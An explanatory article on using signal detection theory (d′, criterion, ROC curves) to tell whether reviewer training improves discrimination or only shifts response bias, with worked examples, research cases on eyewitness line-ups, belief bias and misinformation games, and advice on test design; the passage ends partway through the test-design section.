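# Sensitivity and response bias in measuring gains from reviewer training

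## The two things reviewer training can change

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people decide between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. It separates how well a person can tell the two possibilities apart from how readily that person gives one answer rather than the other. Most performance scores mix these together. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection among the theory's uses. In inspection, the two possibilities are that an item is acceptable or unacceptable.

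A reviewer inspects items, such as machine parts, X-rays, paragraphs of a report or answers from an AI system, and decides whether to flag each one as faulty. Reviewers often catch more errors after training. Their discrimination, the ability to tell faulty work from sound work, may have improved. Or their response bias, the overall tendency to flag items regardless of whether they are faulty, may have shifted. Reviewers who flag more of everything, faulty and sound, will catch more errors even if they are no better at telling the two apart.

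### Two courses with the same gain in errors caught

Suppose some reviewers take a test with 100 error items, which each contain a known error, and 100 clean items, which contain none. They flag 60 of the error items and 20 of the clean ones. Half the reviewers (group A) then take one training course, the other half (group B) take a different one, and everyone takes a second test of the same difficulty.

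| | Error items flagged, of 100 | Clean items flagged, of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60 | 20 |
| Group A, after | 80 | 40 |
| Group B, after | 80 | 20 |

Both groups now catch a third more errors. Group A also flags twice as many clean items as before, while group B flags no more than it did. Group B has clearly learned to tell faulty work from sound work. Group A's reviewers catch 20 more errors but also wrongly flag 20 more clean items. According to the theory, their ability has not changed, although judged by eye, these results could also suggest a small improvement or a small loss.

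Each decision in such a test has one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error item | Hit | Miss |
| Clean item | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates are enough to describe the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of error items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Before training, H is 0.60 and F is 0.20.

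"Sensitivity" means the hit rate in medicine but discrimination in signal detection theory. A course could therefore raise sensitivity in the medical sense without changing it in the other, as Group A's course did. The terms "hit rate" and "discrimination" avoid this ambiguity.

### The evidence scale and the flagging threshold

Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* begins with a radiologist who examines a CT scan for signs of a tumor. The images are hard to read, but the radiologist has to say yes or no. Applied to reviewing, the theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it looks, and that this impression behaves like a single number that nobody else can observe.

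Items of the same kind fall at different points on the scale. Some errors are obvious, while others are buried in footnotes. Some clean items look odd because the phrasing is unusual or the result is surprising, and a reviewer's attention drifts over an afternoon. Error items therefore produce a spread of values, and clean items produce another spread that is lower on average. The two spreads overlap, so no rule, however carefully chosen, can correctly sort every error item that looks fine and every clean item that looks suspicious.

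The usual version of the theory, called the equal-variance model, assumes that both spreads are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same width. In practice the widths often differ, and flag-or-pass answers alone are not enough to detect the difference.

The reviewer flags every item that looks at least as suspicious as some cut-off, called the flagging threshold. The hit rate is the share of the error curve above this threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve above it. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both rates. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, the reviewer can catch more errors while raising fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

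### From rates to d′ and the criterion

Measuring the overlap requires converting rates into distances along the scale, and z-scores do this. A z-score is a value's distance from the average of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the curve's width. Half of any bell curve lies below a z-score of 0, about 84% lies below 1, and about 16% lies below −1. The function z(p) converts a share into a distance by giving the z-score that has the share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Statistical tables list these values, and any spreadsheet can compute them.

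The conversion matters because equal changes in a rate are not equal distances along the scale. Moving a threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation raises a rate from 50% to 60%. Raising it from 89% to 99% requires moving the threshold more than four times as far, because the threshold is then in the thin tail of the curve.

Before training, the reviewers flag 20% of clean items, so their threshold is at the point where 20% of the clean curve lies above it, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the average clean item. They also flag 60% of error items, so more than half of the error curve lies above the threshold, and the average error item is 0.25 standard deviations above it. The average error item is therefore 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 standard deviations above the average clean item.

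That distance is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the measure of discrimination. In general:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell error items from clean ones, and larger values mean a wider separation between the two. A McMaster University teaching page gives 1.095 for the same pair of rates. To more digits the value is 1.09497, which rounds to the 1.09 given here.

Response bias needs its own measure. The neutral place for a threshold is halfway between the two averages, where the curves cross and an item is as likely to have come from one as from the other, provided that both kinds are equally common. Before training that midpoint is at 0.55 and the threshold stands at 0.84, so the reviewers hold back from flagging by 0.29 standard deviations. This distance from the midpoint is the criterion, c:

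c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the reviewer leans towards passing items, and a negative c means they lean towards flagging them. When c is zero, the reviewer misses errors at the same rate as they flag clean items.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.253 | −0.842 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Group A, after | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.842 | −0.253 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
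| Group B, after | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.842 | −0.842 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Group A's d′ did not change. Its reviewers are no better at telling faulty work from sound work than they were before the course, and their hits increased only because c fell. Group B's d′ rose by more than half.

A d′ value is easier to picture as a score on a side-by-side test, in which a reviewer sees one error item and one clean item together and picks the faulty one. The reviewer's threshold wouldn't affect the score, because the reviewer would only need to choose whichever item looked worse. Under the equal-variance model, a d′ of 1.09 corresponds to picking correctly about 78% of the time, and a d′ of 1.68 to about 88%. Group A would score about 78% both before and after the course.

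Group B's criterion, c, also changed, from 0.29 to 0, even though its reviewers became no more willing to flag clean items. Their false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, so their threshold stayed in the same place relative to the clean items. The error curve shifted up the scale, which moved the midpoint between the two curves up to the threshold. Since c measures the threshold's distance from that midpoint, it can change when the threshold does not.

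Group A's result is similarly ambiguous. Its reviewers may have lowered their threshold by 0.59 standard deviations, or they may have kept it where it was while the course made every item, faulty or sound, look 0.59 standard deviations more suspicious. Both explanations predict the same 80% and 40%, and the same c. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) warn in a footnote to *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that a change in response bias doesn't show that the threshold itself has moved. The distinction doesn't affect the verdict on the course, since the reviewers separate the two kinds of item no better under either explanation. It would matter to someone trying to undo the effect, who would need to know whether to correct the reviewers' threshold or how suspicious items look to them.

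Older cases show why it is worth distinguishing sensitivity from response bias. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in response bias, though it looks like eye fatigue, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if sensitivity were declining instead. Hypnosis raises much the same question as group A's course. People sometimes recall more under hypnosis, but they also "recall" more things that never happened, so either their memory has improved or they have become more willing to report things they are unsure of.

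### The ROC curve

Group A's positions before and after training can be plotted on one curve. If d′ stays at 1.09 while the threshold moves down the scale, each threshold gives a false-alarm rate and a hit rate. Plotting hit rates against false-alarm rates gives a smooth arc from the bottom left corner, where reviewers flag nothing, to the top right, where they flag everything. This arc is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the pairs of rates possible at one level of discrimination as the tendency to flag varies.

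| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d′ is 1.09 | Hit rate if d′ is 1.68 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 29% | 52% |
| 10% | 43% | 66% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 30% | 72% | 88% |
| 40% | 80% | 92% |
| 60% | 91% | 97% |

The reviewers began in the 20% row of the middle column. Group A moved down that column to the 40% row, staying on the same curve. Group B moved to the right-hand column, which represents a higher curve. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham explain how to read such plots in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*. A straight diagonal from corner to corner marks performance at chance, and the further a curve bows away from it towards the top left, the better the discrimination.

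Group A's reviewers could in principle have reached 80% and 40% without a course, if someone had told them to flag anything that looked even slightly doubtful. Instructions had this kind of effect in studies of jury decisions that Stanislaw and Todorov cite, where the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. The extra flagging may still be worth having where missing an error has serious consequences, but it is a change of policy, and an instruction costs less than a training programme. Group B's result lies off the original curve, so no instruction about how freely to flag could have produced it.

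### Origins in radar and psychophysics

The curve's name comes from radio engineering, where the "receiver" was a piece of equipment. *Statistical Decision Theory* traces the four outcomes to the Second World War and to decisions such as whether to drop a depth charge on what might be an enemy submarine. The Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan worked out the mathematics in the early 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) reduced the problem to an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise.

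Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, put a person in the place of the receiver and studied how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, took up the approach. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Swets and David Green later extended Tanner's ideas into a general theory of how people detect and tell apart sensory stimuli, especially sounds. The theory's application to people who check AI output is much more recent. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it to analyse how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses d′ and the criterion to study how AI recommendations affect how much evidence people require before they decide.

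### Which class is the signal

In the formulas, a "signal" is whatever the researcher asks people to look for, and researchers who study the detection of bad information have defined it in opposite ways.

When error is the signal, as in the example, flagging a faulty item is a hit and a lower c means more flagging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention, although its reviewers are language models, not people. A hit is rejecting a flawed recommendation, a false alarm is rejecting a correct one, and a more negative c means more rejecting. In the model most prone to rejecting, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how they had been checked. Under this convention, that is a shift towards a *lower* criterion.

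Research on misinformation usually treats truth as the signal. For Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, a hit is a true news item that the reader calls true, and a false alarm is a fake item that the reader calls true. A "conservative" reader wants strong evidence before calling anything true and so calls more of the news false, which in reviewing means flagging *more*. Someone used to the other convention, in which a conservative reviewer flags less, will take the finding to mean the opposite. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect AI advice as a false alarm.

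Treating truth rather than error as the signal reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged. Group A's hit rate after training becomes the share of clean items it accepts, 60%, and its false-alarm rate becomes the share of error items it accepts, 20%. Then d′ is 0.253 + 0.842, or 1.09 as before, and c is +0.29 instead of −0.29. Comparing published values across the two conventions therefore requires reversing the sign of c in one of them, while d′ needs no conversion.

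The sign can also flip because, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c. Negative values then indicate a leaning towards "no". A paper that treats truth as the signal and also drops the minus sign will report group A's criterion as −0.29, the same figure as in the table above, because the two reversals cancel. Before interpreting a reported shift in c, it is safest to find the two underlying rates and check whether people called more of the sound items faulty.

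## What error counts and accuracy scores misstate

Evaluations of training often give a single score instead of the two rates, such as the number of errors caught or the percentage of items judged correctly. All the common scores can change when only response bias has changed. In the first four rows of this table, d′ stays at 1.09 while the reviewers flag more and more freely. Group B is included for comparison.

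| | H | F | % correct, half the items errors | % correct, 80% errors | % correct, 5% errors | H − F | H ÷ F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very cautious | 29% | 5% | 62% | 42% | 92% | 0.24 | 5.8 |
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 70% | 64% | 79% | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Group A, after | 80% | 40% | 70% | 76% | 61% | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Very free | 91% | 60% | 66% | 81% | 43% | 0.31 | 1.5 |
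| Group B, after | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 4.0 |

### Errors caught

The number of errors caught does not measure how reviewers handle clean items, so groups A and B show the same gain. A reviewer can reach the maximum by flagging every item.

Some tests contain only faulty material, so they yield only a count of the faults people catch. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes a study in which people watched a short video about a manipulative technique, such as the false dichotomy, then read a statement that used the technique and had to pick its name from a list. Viewers did better than people who had not seen the video. But the study included no statements free of manipulation, so its researchers could not tell whether the video had also led people to see manipulation where there was none.

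### Percent correct

Percent correct takes clean items into account, which makes it look safer. If p is the share of test items that contain an error, accuracy is

A = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The first term covers the errors that the reviewer flags, and the second covers the clean items that the reviewer passes. Whoever builds the test sets the weights, p and 1 − p, by choosing how many items contain errors, so the same course can appear helpful, harmful or useless. If half the items contain errors, group A's 20-point gain on error items and 20-point loss on clean ones cancel, and accuracy stays at 70%. If 80% contain errors, the gain counts four times as much as the loss, and accuracy rises from 64% to 76%. If only 5% contain errors, accuracy falls from 79% to 61%.

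The mix also determines what a reviewer can score without reading the items. A reviewer who flags every item scores 80% on the test with 80% errors, the same score group B reached by learning. Passing every item gives a score of 95% on the test with 5% errors, which is higher than any score in the table.

An even split between error and clean items removes the worst of this distortion, but not all of it. Group A's accuracy stayed at 70% because its reviewers went from leaning towards passing items to leaning equally far towards flagging them. If they had started as cautiously as the reviewers in the first row and ended with the leaning they actually started with, their accuracy would have risen from 62% to 70% with no gain in ability.

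### H − F and the shape of the ROC curve

The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F) changes with response bias, so it does not reliably correct for over-flagging. Hit and false-alarm rates of 29% and 5% give nearly the same d′ as rates of 60% and 20%, but H − F is 0.24 for the first pair and 0.40 for the second. On a test with equal numbers of error and clean items, H − F also adds no information to percent correct (A), since A = ½ + ½(H − F).

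Subtracting the false-alarm rate (F) from the hit rate (H) would be right if reviewers either recognised an item for certain or guessed. Suppose a reviewer recognises 40% of error items and 40% of clean items for certain, and guesses about the rest. If the reviewer guesses "faulty" a third of the time, the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. If the reviewer guesses "faulty" two-thirds of the time, the rates are 80% and 40%. H − F is 0.40 in both cases, which is the share of items the reviewer recognises.

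This account and signal detection theory fit group A equally well, but they make different predictions for a reviewer who becomes more cautious. If false alarms drop to 5%, the all-or-nothing account predicts that the reviewer will still catch 45% of errors, while a constant d′ of 1.09 predicts 29%. Which prediction is right depends on whether items make a graded or an all-or-nothing impression, and that could differ between tasks such as spotting a misspelt word and judging a doubtful argument.

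Using each score therefore assumes an ROC curve of a particular shape. Pairs of rates with equal H − F lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and pairs with equal H ÷ F lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner. Pairs with equal percent correct lie on a straight line with a slope of (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when half the items contain errors, 0.25 when 80% do and 19 when 5% do. When 5% of items contain errors, reviewers who raise their false-alarm rate by one percentage point must catch another 19% of the errors to keep the same accuracy.

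Reviewers who move along a bowed curve will cross from one of these lines to another, so their score will change even though their ability has not. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that ROCs from many fields tend to be curved, though they also cite work that disputes this.

### Larger samples and replications

Researchers usually respond to a doubtful result by collecting more data. In the Psychonomic Society's *The replicated-misinterpretation crisis*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky summarises an argument by Caren Rotello, Evan Heit and Chad Dubé (2015) that this can make matters worse. When a change in response bias shows up in a score as a change in ability, every new study repeats the error, and researchers grow more confident in it each time.

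Suppose Group A's reviewers make 100 independent decisions on the test with 80% errors before training and 100 after. Their rise in accuracy from 64% to 76% is then about 1.9 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 400 decisions each time, the same rise is about 3.7 standard errors, well past the threshold. The larger study is strong evidence that accuracy on this test went up, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the reviewers got better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

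Rotello, Heit and Dubé's examples include the reporting of suspected child abuse and neglect in the United States, where a national study drew on more than 1,500 agencies and nearly 12,000 case records. According to the Psychonomic Society article, percent correct makes referrals look less accurate for Black children than for white children. Analyses with d′ show either greater accuracy for Black children or only a slight advantage for white children. More records would not settle which score to believe. Rotello, Heit and Dubé recommend collecting confidence ratings, plotting the ROC curve and choosing a measure that matches its shape.

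### Police line-ups and the ratio of hits to false alarms

Their most consequential example concerns eyewitnesses. Police can show a witness all the faces in a line-up together or one at a time. Researchers compared the two procedures by the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. For a reviewer this would be H ÷ F. A meta-analysis by Steblay, Dysart and Wells pooled 72 comparisons with 13,143 participants and found a ratio of 7.72 for faces shown one at a time, 1.34 times the 5.78 for faces shown together. Studies had repeatedly found this advantage, and by 2013 about a third of American police precincts were showing faces one at a time.

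Rotello, Heit and Dubé argue that caution had raised the ratio. Witnesses who see the faces one at a time are less likely to choose anyone, and the ratio tends to rise as people choose less often. In the table above, it nearly doubles, from 3.0 to 5.8, when reviewers of constant ability become very cautious. Later studies, with 5,411 participants in all, compared the two procedures by their ROC curves. None found that witnesses were more accurate when they saw the faces one at a time, and all found some evidence that they were less accurate.

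The ratio is useful for judging how strongly one identification, or one flag, should count as evidence, which a detective needs to know once a witness has picked someone. It is a poor way to compare two procedures or two training courses, because the ratio would rise for either one if people simply chose or flagged less often. By this measure group A got worse, from 3.0 to 2.0, although its discrimination did not change. The parallel between line-ups and reviews is only approximate, because a witness can pick an innocent stand-in as well as the suspect or nobody.

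### Belief bias

The debate over H − F is most developed in research on reasoning. Experimenters show people short logical arguments and ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises. People accept more arguments as valid when the conclusion is believable, a tendency known as belief bias. Here "valid" is the signal, so H is the share of valid arguments that people accept and F is the share of invalid ones they accept.

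Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) ran the classic experiment, and Trippas and colleagues reproduce its results. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the rates from two later experiments by Dubé, Rotello and Heit (2010). The last two columns follow from those rates.

| | H | F | H − F | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evans and colleagues, believable conclusions | 92% | 92% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
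| Evans and colleagues, unbelievable conclusions | 46% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.30 |
| Dubé and colleagues, believable conclusions | 86% | 61% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Dubé and colleagues, unbelievable conclusions | 68% | 32% | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Dubé and colleagues, people told 85% are valid | 79% | 67% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Dubé and colleagues, people told 15% are valid | 55% | 31% | 0.24 | 0.62 |

H − F is larger for unbelievable conclusions in both experiments that varied believability. For about thirty years, researchers took this pattern to mean that people reason better when they distrust the conclusion, and built theories to explain why. Dubé, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings and found that the results for both kinds of conclusion fell on a single curved ROC. On their account, a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" without changing how well they reason.

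In the experiment behind the last two rows, two groups judged identical sets of abstract problems, half of them valid. One group was told that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. H − F was twice as large in the second group. But d′ also differed between the groups, by a similar proportion, so the result is not clean evidence that a change in how often people say "valid" can by itself move the score. Either the instruction changed how well people reasoned, or d′ is itself distorted here, which can happen when valid and invalid problems differ in spread.

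Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011, defending an older model that assumes straight ROCs. They argued that the ROC is straight when people simply answer "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most of this research, and that the older model described even the new data somewhat better. They concluded that belief bias is more than a response bias.

Kellen and Dubé, who were on opposite sides of this exchange, later worked together on the meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues, which covers 993 participants in 22 studies that collected confidence ratings. The team found that believability does not generally affect how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the effect varies from person to person, apparently with reasoning ability.

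Other evidence suggests that beliefs do sometimes change the quality of reasoning. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes experiments in which people saw two arguments side by side and chose the valid one, a test that removes the effect of response bias. The first two experiments found no belief bias. In the third, people could view only one set of premises at a time, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. The 1983 results don't fit a pure response-bias account either, at least under the equal-variance model, because points with d′ values of 0 and 1.30 lie on different ROC curves. Researchers using H − F made a general claim that hasn't held up, but some of the effects they reported may be real.

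Rotello and Heit found a related problem in brain-imaging studies of belief bias, which compared accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) with accuracy on problems where they conflict. With equal numbers of each kind of problem, the difference between the two accuracy scores exactly equals the difference in how often people say "valid" to believable and to unbelievable conclusions. The accuracy gap can therefore reflect response bias rather than the difficulty of resolving a conflict. In the 2010 data with believable and unbelievable conclusions, accuracy was 77% when logic and belief agreed and 54% when they conflicted, while people said "valid" to 73.5% of believable conclusions and 50% of unbelievable ones. Rotello and Heit then applied the calculation to the abstract problems, treating the group told to expect 85% valid as if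 it had seen the believable ones. They got 74% accuracy for "agreement" and 44% for "conflict", although those problems contained nothing to believe or disbelieve.

A trainer could make this mistake with writing style. Suppose reviewers flag clumsy prose more often than polished prose, whether or not it contains an error. They will score higher on clumsy items than on polished ones when the items contain errors, and lower when they don't. These differences would measure only how much more often the reviewers flag clumsy prose.

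### Differences in mean ratings

Some tests ask people to rate each item on a scale instead of answering yes or no. The usual score is the mean rating of one kind of item minus the mean rating of the other. Ratings contain more information than yes-or-no answers, but this score discards the information needed to separate discrimination from response bias.

Higham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from Higham's own teaching. In Canada, where he began teaching, the average undergraduate essay earned about 70%. He used that standard for his first batch of essays in Britain, then learned that 70% is a first-class mark there and marked them again with a target average of about 62%. His opinion of the essays had not changed, but he now required better work for the same mark.

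Higham and colleagues then calculated how this affects a difference between means. In their model, people rate the truthfulness of news items from 1 to 7, and the average true item looks one standard deviation more truthful than the average fake one. Six cut-offs divide these impressions into the seven ratings. The mean rating is the sum of each scale value multiplied by the share of items that receive it. The researchers moved the cut-offs but kept the items the same.

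| How people use the scale | Mean for true items | Mean for fake items | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole scale, centred | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 |
| More evidence required for each rating | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s, centred | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 |

The difference more than doubles between the first row and the last, though people in the two rows lean neither way and discriminate equally well. They differ only in how readily they use the ends of the scale. A course that taught reviewers only to use the ends more readily could therefore double the difference. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which runs from 0.5 at chance to 1 for perfect discrimination, varied by only 0.019 across the three cases.

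A shift in the cut-offs that lowers both means rarely lowers them equally, so subtracting one mean from the other does not cancel its effect. Higham and colleagues believe this problem has misled researchers in at least one study of a game that trains players to resist fake news.

### Recovering H and F from published figures

A paper that gives only one of these scores may still contain enough to work out both rates. Often the missing figure is the overall flag rate, q, which is the share of all test items that reviewers flagged:

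q = pH + (1 − p)F

Adding this to the formula for accuracy makes F cancel, which leaves

H = (A + q − 1 + p)/(2p)

F = (q − pH)/(1 − p)

We can check the calculation against the believable problems in Rotello and Heit's table. Half of these problems are valid, people called 73.5% of all the problems valid, and accuracy was 62.5%. This gives H = 0.625 + 0.735 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.86 and F = (0.735 − 0.43)/0.5 = 0.61, which match the published rates.

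Other combinations also work if the paper gives p or the numbers of error and clean items needed to calculate it. Precision, in the last row, is the share of flagged items that are faulty.

| The paper reports | H | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy A and flag rate q | (A + q − 1 + p)/(2p) | (q − pH)/(1 − p) |
| Accuracy A and hit rate H | as given | 1 − (A − pH)/(1 − p) |
| Difference D = H − F and flag rate q | q + (1 − p)D | q − pD |
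| Precision P and hit rate H | as given | pH(1 − P)/[P(1 − p)] |

Rounding can make the recovered H inaccurate when few items contain errors. If a paper rounds A and q to whole percentages, each may be off by up to half a percentage point. The recovered H may then be off by up to one point when half the items contain errors, and by up to ten points when 5% do. The recovered rates are also group averages, and a d′ calculated from average rates may differ from the average reviewer's d′.

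An accuracy score reported without a flag rate gives only a lower limit on d′. On an evenly split test, a score of 70% could come from hit and false-alarm rates of 70% and 30%, which give a d′ of 1.05, the lowest possible for that score under the equal-variance model. It could also come from rates of 45% and 5%, which give a d′ of 1.52. Two such scores, from before and after training, therefore don't show whether discrimination rose or fell. Mean ratings are worse, because they can't be converted to hit and false-alarm rates unless the paper also reports how often people used each point on the scale.

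If a study never tested clean items, the reviewers' sensitivity cannot be calculated from their hit rate. A hit rate of 80% gives a d′ of 2.49 if the reviewers would have flagged 5% of clean items, 1.68 if 20%, and 0 if 80%. Rotello, Heit and Dubé found the same omission in a large replication project. Thirty-one laboratories, with more than 4,000 participants, confirmed that witnesses who describe a culprit in words are less likely to pick him out of a line-up afterwards. Every line-up contained the culprit, so the results cannot show whether the witnesses became worse at recognising him or less willing to choose anyone. If they became less willing to choose, an identification after a description could deserve more trust than usual.

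## Designing the test

No formula can separate the effect of a course from that of an easier second test, so the test's designers have to prevent such problems in advance. In the basic design, reviewers take a test, are randomly assigned to take the course or not, and then all take a second test. Each further design choice rules out a particular wrong conclusion.

### Clean items that resemble the error items

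A test with very few clean items is nearly as bad as a test with none. If a reviewer sees only two clean items, their false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to show anything but a drastic change. A test needs more items to detect a smaller gain.

Clean items should also be about as hard to judge as the error items. Seabrooke and colleagues describe a case where they were not. Bad News is a browser game in which players learn six misinformation techniques by posing as people who spread misinformation. Roozenbeek and van der Linden first evaluated it in 2019, when more than 14,000 people rated headlines before and after playing. The researchers had made up the false headlines, so readers could not be sure about them, but the true ones had been widely reported and were rated close to the top of the scale before anyone played. Discrimination appeared to improve slightly,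 but Seabrooke and colleagues argue that a score so near its ceiling can't show what the game did.

The same thing could happen to group A from the earlier example, whose course only made reviewers flag more. If the clean items in its test had looked 1.5 standard deviations less suspicious than ordinary ones, hits would still have risen from 60% to 80%, but false alarms only from 1% to 4%. If each reviewer saw ten such items, two-thirds of the reviewers would flag none of them even after the course. Group A would then look much like group B, whose reviewers did learn.

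Error items and clean items should match in topic and style. If an AI system wrote every error item and a professional editor wrote every clean one, reviewers could score well by recognising the editor's writing. Some clean items should also show the warning signs that the course teaches. Bad News, for example, trains players to notice polarising language, but Seabrooke and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hart and colleagues that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers. If only the false headlines in a test were polarising, players could score well by distrusting anything polarising, even though the same habit would lead them to distrust accurate but polarising reporting outside the test.

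One way to closely match documents with and without errors is to prepare two versions of each document, one with an error and one without, and show each reviewer only one of them. Someone then has to check the clean versions carefully, because if a reviewer finds an error nobody knew about, it will be counted as a false alarm instead of a hit.

### Different items before and after, in both orders

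Reviewers who see the same items twice may remember them, or may have discussed them between tests. Using new items for the second test solves this, but the new items may be easier. Researchers can deal with this by counterbalancing two sets of items, so that half the reviewers, chosen at random, take set 1 first and the other half take set 2 first.

Say a course raises d′ by 0.20, and set 2 is easier than set 1 by 0.30:

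| Order | d′, first test | d′, second test | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1, then set 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| Set 2, then set 1 | 1.30 | 1.20 | −0.10 |
| Average | 1.15 | 1.35 | +0.20 |

A trainer who used only the first order would report two and a half times the true gain, and one who used only the second would conclude that the course did harm. The average of the two changes gives the true gain if the course helps equally with both sets. The difference in difficulty between the sets is half the difference between the two changes, or 0.30.

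In *Inoculation against conspiracy theories*, Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023) recruited 1,002 adults from Indian universities, who rated the reliability of eight Indian headlines, played Bad News and then rated eight others. Everyone saw the two sets in the same order. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the data with ROC curves and found that discrimination had improved, with an effect size d of 0.45. (This d, which is not d′, expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.) Most other studies of the game had found no improvement, and this one had no obvious ceiling effect to explain the different result.

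Seabrooke and colleagues saw three possible explanations: the Indian headlines, the Indian participants, or a second set that was easier to judge. They repeated the study with the same headlines and 150 Indian nationals from Prolific, an online recruitment service, of whom 74 saw the sets in the original order and 76 in reverse. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was about ten to one in favour of no change. Response bias did not change significantly either.

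The re-run suggests that an easier second set did not produce the original gain. If it had, the 74 people who saw the original order should have improved and the other 76 should have got worse, but there was no such pattern. The group of 74 was large enough to show an effect of the original size, since if the true effect were 0.45, a group that size would show a significant gain more than 95% of the time.

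So the re-run casts doubt on the original gain but doesn't explain it. The two samples differed in more than size. Iyengar and colleagues found participants through several recruiters at affiliated colleges, while the Prolific participants were all fluent in English and more than half had postgraduate education. The headlines were also older by the time of the re-run, and the game's makers update it periodically. Even without these differences, a sample of 150 could have been too small to detect a much smaller improvement.

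The re-run gives better evidence that the order of the sets can affect *response bias*. People who saw the original order rated headlines as less reliable overall after the game (p = 0.03), while those who saw the reverse order did not. If the researchers had used only the original order, they would probably have reported that the game makes people more sceptical. Even that shift is doubtful, because its Bayes factor was close to 1, meaning the data fit both hypotheses about equally well.

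Both studies also used tests with six false headlines and only two true ones, a weakness that swapping can't fix. A person's AUC is the share of true-false pairs in which the true headline gets the higher rating, with ties counting half. Each true headline is in six of the 12 pairs, so one oddly worded true headline can distort half of everyone's score. Recruiting 1,002 people gives a precise estimate for those two headlines but provides little evidence about true headlines in general.

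### A group without training

Reviewers can answer differently on a second test even without taking a course, because they get used to the format, get tired, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Neither study of Indian headlines had a control group, so even a clear gain could have come from one of these causes.

Such changes can be large. In a 118-person experiment by Maertens and colleagues (2021), listed in Seabrooke and colleagues' review, people who played Bad News became much more inclined to call headlines unreliable (d = 1.40). The control group also became more inclined to do so, by more than a third as much (d = 0.55). In another experiment, people discriminated better after playing Tetris, although Seabrooke and colleagues think the headlines were probably responsible.

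The effect of a course is therefore the change in the trained group minus the change in the untrained group. It isn't enough to test each group separately and find a significant gain only in the trained one. The two gains could be almost equal, with one just past the threshold for significance and the other just short of it.

The untrained group's activity between the tests also matters. Playing Tetris takes as long as playing Bad News, but Tetris players see no misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues would prefer a control group that gets the same material and game elements but no training in spotting fake news. For a reviewing course, the control group could read the same practice documents for the same length of time without a teacher. If the trained group still does better, the teaching is responsible, not mere exposure to the documents.

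### A group told only to be more suspicious

Adding a group that gets no training can show how large a gain an instruction alone would produce. Before the second test, its members read a short instruction, such as "Many of these documents contain errors that are easy to miss. Flag anything that looks doubtful."

The second test might then come out like this:

| | H | F | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
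| No training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| Told only to be more suspicious | 72% | 30% | 1.11 |
| Took the course | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |

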